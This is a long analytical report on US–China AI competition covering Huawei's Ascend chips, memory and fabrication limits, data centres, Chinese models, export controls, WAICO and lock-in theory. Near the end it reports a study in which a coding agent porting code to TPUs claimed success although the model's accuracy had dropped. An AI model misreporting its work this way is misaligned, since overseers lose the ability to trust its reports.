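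### Huawei's chips

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the research group Epoch AI. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 2,000 trillion for the Ascend. Epoch AI expects this gap to grow from about seven times to 17.5 times in 2027.

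The Ascend compares better on memory speed, which often matters more when a model is answering users. The 950DT version moves 4 terabytes per second, half as much as the B300. Huawei has not published a price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, also half the B300's price. For each dollar, a buyer would then get the same memory speed but only about 30% of the calculating power.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the number Jeffrey Kessler had given Congress. But a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the total does not show what China could make alone. For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, based on the memory available for each version:

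| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Fast Chinese memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign memory |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the top of its range, Huawei reaches only 6%. The smuggling estimates are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

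Nvidia and Huawei are much closer within China, where Nvidia has 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Government policy helps Huawei. Regulators have told new data centres that received state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Demand for Huawei's chips is also strong. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei for more chips, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

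### Memory and chipmaking

Huawei's main constraint at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American restrictions took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT, whose HBM is about two generations behind the best.

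Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It multiplies the ratio of Nvidia's usable memory to Huawei's by the same ratio for computing power per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

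CXMT's expansion should ease the memory shortage, but Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips will improve so quickly. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Chip fabrication is the longer-term limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. The think tank CNAS, cited by Heffernan, estimates that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

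Large chips suffer most, because one defect can ruin a whole piece of silicon. Suppose, as Epoch AI does, that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, each measuring 137 square millimetres. At the same density of defects, the share of larger pieces that work is:

share that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

This gives 18% for a piece of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, and 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller size for this reason, although it leaves less room for computing circuits.

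China is also trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines. In July 2026 a state-backed company reportedly began producing the country's first immersion deep-ultraviolet machines (Choyleva, *China is betting on spreading AI*). These are one class below ASML's best, and SMIC already uses imported ones. If the Chinese machines work well, they will make SMIC harder to cut off but will not close the gap with TSMC. Their success is uncertain, since another Chinese company announced an immersion machine in 2023 that no factory has used, as Heffernan notes.

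Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026. It does not expect to do this with an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

### Large systems and software

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. In 4-bit calculations, the SuperPoD's top speed equals that of about 17 racks of Nvidia B300 chips.

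How much of that speed a customer gets depends on how the chips exchange data. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, and congestion on shared links may slow data travelling between distant chips. The design works well if software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

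Software is a weakness too. Huawei has offered CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, since 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei has since published much of CANN's code and designed the Ascend 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to find CANN's faults and help fix them.

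### Data centres and clouds

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

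China is short of chips rather than electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 170 megawatts for computing equipment at Horinger and about 946 at Colossus 2. The Chinese site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so it gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt. China can tolerate some of this inefficiency because it has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

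Chinese companies also use a lot of foreign hardware. The Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly rents in Malaysia provide about as much computing power as the whole Horinger site. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ServerNews, that the computing power available to China equals 4.6 million H100s and will reach 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, and 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be in foreign clouds. BIS's new limit on renting chips may reduce the foreign cloud figure.

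American cloud companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese companies are nevertheless expanding abroad. Alibaba Cloud aims to have 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2032. Tencent offered DeepSeek V4 to foreign customers through Singapore on the day the model was released. Users abroad could therefore rent a Chinese model from a Chinese cloud without any Chinese chips leaving China.

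### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

The gap is smallest in models. According to Stanford's AI Index, the best Chinese model in March 2026 was 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Preference rankings can miss differences on harder tasks, such as the hacking tests in which Kimi K3 fell well behind the leading American models.

The Institute for Progress puts the overall American lead at about six and a half months. It estimates that American developers have 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the gap between the two figures to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that Chinese companies do this maliciously.

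Chinese models are also cheap. Choyleva cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost an average of $0.03 per test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage, because V4-Flash is the smaller of its two V4 models and Fable was Anthropic's most capable public model. But a business may not need the better model to sort invoices or check products on an assembly line.

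### Running DeepSeek without Nvidia

DeepSeek has provided the best evidence that Chinese chips can run a strong model for large numbers of users. It adapted V4 to Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with data from its live service. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* compares the results with those of a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, from the same generation as the B300.

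| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wait for the first word | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Tokens read per second, per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan ($17.60) | About 320 yuan |

Users would hardly notice a difference of 72 milliseconds, but DeepSeek needs nearly three Ascend chips to earn as much as it does from one Nvidia chip. If an Ascend costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, DeepSeek earns about three-quarters as much revenue per dollar spent on Ascend chips as on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not publish its spending on chips, electricity or maintenance, so its profit on either chip is unknown.

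Better software produced much of the improvement. TecnoAndroid reports that output per Ascend chip rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, with no change to the chip. Other companies can now use DeepSeek's code instead of repeating the work.

DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips. DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, as Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* notes, and the data comes from both. Huawei's chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when running models, but of eight to ten when training the largest ones. It finds no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's initial training, the most demanding stage.

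Another Chinese company, the delivery business Meituan, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this technically feasible. The model has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated total of roughly 10^25 operations (6 × active parameters × tokens), a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. LongCat is competent but performs below the leading models.

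The final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, compared with around five on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. A developer would also need the chips for months of experiments beforehand. Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

### Why models leave China and chips stay

A developer can copy a model for almost nothing without taking anything away from users in China, but each Ascend chip sold to a Brazilian company leaves one fewer for Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Christophe Batiard, Huawei's technology director for Europe, told Lupa.cz that the company had no current plans to sell its AI chips and servers in Europe and would serve China first. In Latin America, Huawei is considering using Ascend chips in its own cloud services. Mark Chen, who heads that business,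 would not give a date and said the 950 series was still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Huawei is still preparing a foreign market for its AI chips. The French supermarket chain Auchan and the Turkish bank İşbank spoke at its 2026 conference in Shanghai, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026). Foreign companies already buy Huawei equipment such as storage and networking gear, and could add AI chips later.

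China could also export computing power by building data centres abroad with American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could make this possible, although few of those chips have reached the mainland.

Spreading models also suits the Chinese government's strategy. Choyleva argues that China is betting on making AI cheap and common because it cannot get enough of the best chips to win on ability alone. Even the export licences that Chinese ministries proposed in October would be automatic for newly published weights.

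Users can run downloaded Chinese models without adopting the rest of China's AI stack, so these models give China little leverage over them. To build a technology bloc, China would need to supply layers it can withhold, and its biggest shortage among these is in chips.

### The American warning about Ascend chips

Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. The Commerce Department stated on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon reworded the statement to warn companies only about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

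The argument is based on the foreign direct product rules, under which Huawei's suppliers may have needed a licence from BIS to make the chips. Someone who knowingly uses a chip made or sold without that licence can also break American law, even in a country with no such rule. The first wording treated every Ascend user as a violator. Under the second, whether a user breaks the law depends on how the particular chip was made and whether BIS had approved it.

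A buyer can hardly check this, so the softer wording may deter it almost as much. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists prison, fines and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. For a cloud company that relies on Nvidia, losing access to American goods could cost far more than it would save by buying from Huawei.

China's Commerce Ministry objected that the reworded measure was still discriminatory. It warned that any organisation or person who carried out the American measure, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law, including the law against foreign sanctions. A European bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could therefore get into trouble in the United States for using Ascend chips and in China for refusing them because of the American guidance. The bank would be safer if it could point to an ordinary commercial reason for its choice, such as price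 or performance. Few foreign companies have had to choose, since Huawei has few chips to export.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and BRICS

China's diplomacy emphasises what the country can supply easily. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At a conference the next day, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as China's answer to the call of the "Global South", the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that he also promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good". Many analysts see WAICO as a rival to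 Pax Silica.

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* has the fullest list of members. Twelve are in Asia, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Ten are in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. No European Union member signed, and neither did India or the Gulf states that had negotiated for American chips.

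Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also three of the five countries for which BIS introduced new licence requirements in November. Membership cannot fully explain the requirements, because the other two countries, Singapore and Thailand, did not join.

What the organisation can do is less clear. Xinhua describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua does not mention a budget, a power to make binding rules or a duty to use Chinese technology. The first practical benefit may come from China's draft export rules, which would offer easier terms for technology trade between members.

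United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a principle that applies to China as much as to the United States.

Xi made another offer in September, at the summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He proposed an open-source AI community in which members would cooperate on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). The summit did not formally adopt the proposal. Developers in those countries can download Chinese models without such a community, but its training might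 help governments and companies that lack the engineers to run them.

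## How far the world has divided

Twenty-nine countries have signed up to WAICO and others have joined Pax Silica, which suggests that governments are choosing sides. The technology countries use matters as much as the agreements they sign, and it differs from one layer of the AI stack to the next. A government can sign an agreement in Shanghai and still fill its data centres with Nvidia chips.

### What would count as division

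Global market shares are not enough to determine how far the world has divided, because they can be the same in a divided world and a mixed one. For example, if ten countries of equal size together buy half their AI from American companies and half from Chinese ones, five might buy only American and five only Chinese, or each of the ten might buy half from each side.

A useful measure has to start inside each country. Let p be the American share of what a country buys from American and Chinese suppliers in one layer. If someone picks two units at random, such as two chips, the chance that they come from different sides is:

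mix = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The result is 0 for a country that buys from one side only and 0.5 for a country split evenly. In a divided world, most countries score close to 0, with many on each side. If all countries buy from the same side, they also score 0, but that side dominates and third countries are not divided.

| Layer | What p should measure | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power in the country, by the chip designer's nationality | Counts of cloud sites and state-backed projects |
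| Cloud | Computing power rented, by the operator's nationality | Counts of cloud sites |
| Models | Text processed, by the developer's nationality | Base models of state projects, downloads, traffic on routing services |
| Rules | Agreements signed (a list, not a share) | Membership lists |

The available data are too thin to calculate p country by country, but they do allow a rough comparison of the layers.

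### Chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI computing power a country has on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who designed the chips. They studied nine public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe that together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models.

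In an earlier census of six cloud providers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins called countries that can train models the "Compute North", those equipped mainly to run trained models the "Compute South", and those with no AI chips in a public cloud the "Compute Desert". Most of the world falls in the last group, so the widest gap in hardware is between countries with such chips and those without. Both studies leave out private and government machines.

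CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. By June 2026 it included 184 projects in 67 countries, and Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of those that build computing infrastructure, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these had an American one, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects disclosed an American partner.

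Of the 55% of entries outside the 45% figure, many do not specify a chip and some use AMD's, which are also American. The index also counts every project equally, so a French supercomputer partition with 112 AMD processors carries the same weight as an Abu Dhabi cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia processors.

Even so, CNAS finds it hard to imagine any state computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term, and Huawei is keeping most of its chips at home, so p is probably close to 1 in almost every country with AI chips. The hardware market is split between China and everyone else, and even China still uses many American chips.

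### Clouds

A data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it, and the operator's nationality is a better one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a government's legal claim over a site gives it real control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it. The American and Chinese governments can also make demands of their own cloud companies about sites abroad.

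By that measure, South-East Asia is mixed. *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (Muhammad, 2026), a column for a Chinese state outlet, counts 37 availability zones (separate sites within a cloud region) run there by Chinese companies and 30 by American ones. The count doesn't show how large or full a zone is, or whether it has AI chips. In the census by Hawkins and colleagues, 41% of cloud regions had no AI chips. A Chinese cloud abroad may also run on Nvidia hardware, in which case the same building counts as Chinese by cloud provider and American by chip supplier.

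### Models

The three available measures of models give different answers.

State projects that build on foreign models use American ones more than any others. Of about 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose a base model, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. A project that uses several base models can be counted more than once. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found 36 uses of base models across 23 projects in the index's first edition.

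Muhammad cites China's industry ministry as ranking the country first in the world for downloads of open-source models. Downloads don't show how many people use a model, however, since a bank may download one once and serve a million customers with it, while a hobbyist may download ten and use none.

Chinese models have an even stronger lead on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection. In the first week of April 2026, they processed 12.96 trillion tokens (pieces of text) on the service, 4.27 times as many as American models did, and the six most-used models were all Chinese. These figures come from a Chinese news agency article that AFPBB News republished as *中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し*.

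OpenRouter's users are not typical, though. They are developers who compare models and can switch to a cheaper one in minutes, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in the data. The sample is also small. Muhammad reports that by November, users of a single Tencent office product were using more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, they would use as many tokens in about three hours as OpenRouter's Chinese traffic totaled in that whole week in April.

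Timing explains part of the disagreement. The CNAS index includes projects dating back to 2023, when Llama was the obvious choice, while OpenRouter's figures cover one week in 2026. In between, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, the lead in open-weight models passed from Meta to Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese base models were almost absent from state projects before 2025. By mid-2026 they appeared in six countries: Alibaba's Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and a model built with help from the Chinese company 01.AI in Kazakhstan.

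Surveys of AI adoption do not help much in measuring how far the world has divided. According to 何, in *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*, Stanford's AI Index ranks Singapore second in the world, with more than 60% of people using generative AI. That figure does not distinguish ChatGPT users from DeepSeek users.

### Singapore's language model

Singapore is the best-known case of a country switching from American to Chinese AI models, though the usual account is too simple. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million state programme and, as the minister Tan (2025) acknowledged in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, does not compete with the world's leading models. In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*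 (2025) reported that AI Singapore had moved from Llama to Qwen.

The new version used Alibaba's Qwen as its base model. Alibaba gave technical support and trained Qwen on another 100 billion tokens in South-East Asian languages, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the model. It ranked first among open-source models of its size in a test of those languages that AI Singapore designed.

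But Llama was no longer the only base by then. Ng and Teo (2025), in *SEA-LION*, had already presented two versions side by side, one built on Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. The programme kept Gemma when it added Qwen:

| Version | Date | Main base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None (trained from scratch) |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama |
| 3 | By April 2025 | Llama, Gemma |
| 4 | From August 2025 | Gemma, Qwen, Apertus (Swiss) |
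| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen, Gemma |
| 5 | November 2026 | Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron (Nvidia) |

The entry for version 5 comes from LLM Reference's catalogue *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, which lists a Qwen model as the largest of that version. A manager at AI Singapore described the approach to GovInsider as a "multi-architectural strategy" (*What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*).

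Users seem to prefer the Chinese base, though not overwhelmingly. Downloads listed on AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page total about 4,800 for the Qwen versions, 2,300 for Gemma and 500 for Apertus, so Qwen has 63% of a very small total. For the American and Chinese versions alone, p is about 0.33 and the mix score is 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* page gives the model's speed on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200. A Singaporean who uses this model is using Chinese parameters, adjusted with Singaporean public money and data, probably on American chips.

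Leslie Teo, who leads the project, told 何 that sovereignty means having a choice. Suppliers know that if they charge too much, his team will say "thank you, goodbye". In the worst case, the team could train a model from scratch again, though it could not manufacture its own chips.

### The Emirates and Egypt

The United Arab Emirates has tied itself to American technology more publicly than almost any other country, and its chip and cloud purchases are consistent with that. The index lists a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi that Oracle operates with Nvidia chips. But the Emirates is one of the five countries where a state-backed project uses Qwen, a Chinese model. The country's p is therefore near 1 for chips and lower for models.

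Egypt leans further towards China. Besides the state-backed project that uses Qwen, Muhammad reports that Chinese companies have paid computing and training costs for some Egyptian start-ups. Huawei's programme offers up to $150,000 in cloud credits per company, and an Arabic model with 100 billion parameters is based on Huawei's Pangu. These are a columnist's examples of Chinese generosity, and they do not show what share of Egypt's computing this support makes up. Egypt can still buy advanced American chips under licence.

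### Members of both sides' institutions

The world looks most divided in formal membership. None of the Pax Silica signatories named earlier, such as Japan, India and the Emirates, is among the 29 WAICO founders that Supercar Blondie lists. Pax Silica has grown since its launch, so some of its other members may also belong to WAICO.

Some countries have looser ties to both blocs. India signed Pax Silica and belongs to BRICS, where Xi proposed his open-source AI community. Singapore also signed Pax Silica. In November 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed China's proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation with South-East Asia, according to The Business Times' *Daily Debrief*.

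Joining WAICO does not cut a country off from American chips. At least seven of its founders, including China, Russia and Cambodia, are in the embargoed group D:5, but most of the others can still buy American chips, some with a licence. The founders may also have joined for reasons unrelated to suppliers. aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones made development its main concern. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years.

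South Africa is also a founder, but you can tell little from its signature about whose technology it will use. The University of Cape Town is building a shared AI computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million, and hopes to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the centre's third year. The university has not disclosed whose chips the centre will run on.

Membership in WAICO or Pax Silica is also a poor guide to whose models a country uses. Of the six countries whose state projects use Chinese base models, only Kazakhstan helped found WAICO. Two of the others, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed Pax Silica.

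### Mixed use, divided rules

The world is more mixed than divided between American and Chinese technology. In the cases with usable data, countries mostly do not choose the same side for models, chips, clouds and agreements. Outside China, one side dominates chips, both sides compete in clouds and models, and only the agreements form two separate groups. The overall judgement rests on a few countries and on data that cover governments better than ordinary companies.

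The layers are also moving in different directions. Dependence on American chips is probably growing, because infrastructure made up 80% of new state projects in the first half of 2026, and few buyers have another source. Chinese models have spread quickly, but American developers are now competing for the same users. Amazon has Ergo, and in October the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model that it compares with a leading Chinese one, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026). A lead in open-weight models can disappear within a year, as Meta's did.

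Some governments are moving away from both sides. The number of state-backed models trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year, reaching 21 by June 2026. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Washington's order in June to block Anthropic's models gave governments another reason to build their own. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch".

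The rules are becoming more divisive. BIS's November 2026 rule counted Huawei's cloud operations in Brazil against the country's access to American chips. If Washington extended that reasoning to models, Singapore and the Emirates would have to choose between Qwen models and Nvidia chips. Under the November rule, both countries can still run Chinese models on American chips.

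## Dependence and lock-in

If Washington made Singapore choose between Qwen models and Nvidia chips, the damage would depend on how much Singapore lost by giving one up and how hard it was to replace. Dependence and lock-in can occur separately. Dependence means relying on a supplier whose withdrawal would hurt the user more than the supplier. Lock-in means that changing supplier is so difficult or expensive that the user stays even when a better one exists.

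A country building its first AI data centre is not locked in to Nvidia, since it has no old software to protect, but it still depends on the company because no other supplier could deliver as many chips of the same quality. A ministry that has built its software and training courses around a downloaded copy of Qwen is locked in because replacing the model would be expensive, even though Alibaba cannot take it away.

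### Three theories

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the classic account of dependence, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade gives a country power. The "supply effect" is that imports make it richer and better armed, and the "influence effect" is that it gains power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which by the late 1930s bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, although these were a tiny share of German imports. A country that gains more from trade is more dependent on it, because it would lose more if the trade stopped, so being dependent does not prove that it made a bad deal.

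Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explained how early and partly accidental choices can persist. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, restates the model with numbers. Some users prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each values the preferred one at 10 and the other at 8, and both become more useful as more people adopt them:

value to a new user = 10 or 8 + (previous adopters ÷ 10)

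Once technology A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer technology B choose A, and B never catches up. In a second version of the model, everyone has the same tastes. A's value to a user starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. With more than 30 adopters each, B would be better for everyone. But the first user picks A because it starts with the higher value, and every later user does the same because B still has no adopters.

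The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could sell below cost at first and earn the money back later. Free Chinese models, Huawei's cloud credits for Egyptian start-ups and American export loans all look like attempts to do this. Puffert replies that people often cannot tell in time which technology will turn out better. A ministry choosing an AI stack in 2026 has the same difficulty, but two rich sets of suppliers are competing for its business, which makes Arthur's worst outcome less likely.

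Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, turned from pairs of trading partners to networks. Networks such as bank messaging tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it has domestic laws and agencies that can compel the companies running the hub. At the time they thought the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

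Both effects now appear in AI. BIS's November 2026 rule requires exporters to find out who uses a data centre, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order cut foreigners off from two models.

### The lock-in argument

The claim that technology blocs trap the countries in them rests on four premises:

1. The first AI stack a country adopts shapes what it buys later.
2. Changing to another stack is costly.
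3. The supplier or its government can cut the country off or impose worse terms.
4. It will do so, or threaten to.

The first two premises describe lock-in. The third and fourth turn it into political power. None of them holds equally well in every layer:

| Layer | Does the first choice persist? | Cost of switching | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and CUDA | Partly, through software | High for specialised code, falling for standard code | Future deliveries and support |
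| Cloud contracts | Often, through stored data and the provider's own tools | Moderate to high | The whole service |
| Models used over a network | Rarely | Usually low | The whole service, within hours |
| Downloaded models | Rarely | Low to moderate | Only later versions |
| Trained staff | Yes, for years | Mostly time | Nothing |

### Chips and CUDA

AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones replace them. Puffert notes that lock-in caused only by old equipment lasts only as long as the equipment does. Large cloud companies typically write off servers over about five or six years, so a buyer gets regular chances to change supplier.

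A technical standard can outlast the equipment built for it. Many railways still use a track width that began with horse-drawn coal carts, because wheels must fit the track and no railway replaces all its track and trains at once. A data-centre owner is less locked in, since it can install AMD chips beside older Nvidia ones and give each group its own work. Saudi Arabia's Humain buys from both companies.

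The short lifetimes of AI chips reduce lock-in but increase dependence. A buyer has to return to the market every few years, and each time it may need a new licence. If it is refused one, it can keep running the chips it has, but its data centre falls further behind each year.

Software ties users to Nvidia. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, calls software the largest practical barrier to using other kinds of chips. The most promising solution it identifies is tools such as Triton and MLIR, which let programmers write code once and translate it for different hardware. *More with Less* (2026) cites an estimate that adapting 100,000 lines of scientific code by hand would cost at least $11 million.

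Coding agents are making it much cheaper to move software between chips in the easier cases. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code move ten small research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. Eight still worked as intended. The typical project cost $9.74 in AI usage and took under two hours, with a couple of human interventions. The projects already used PyTorch, which handles much of the difference between chips, and the researchers had excluded those likely to be hardest to move.

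Checking the results was harder than writing the code. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and about half of the failures produced no error message. In a separate test on four TPUs, the agent reported success although the model's accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. A software library had limited the size of each chip's updates before averaging them instead of afterwards. A bank or hospital would need to pay for careful testing as well as for the agent.

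TPUs are also American, so moving to them reduces a country's dependence on Nvidia but not on Washington. Moving to Chinese chips is harder. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes running two demanding AI systems on 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. Yu needed 12 patches to Huawei's version of the model-serving software and had to turn off several features that would have made it faster. Under heavy use, hardware faults sometimes stopped the service, but both systems eventually gave correct results.

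AI tools are also worse at writing code for some less familiar chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. One agent wrote correct kernels for 87% of the operations on Nvidia hardware but only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese company. Newer AI models have since overtaken those tested.

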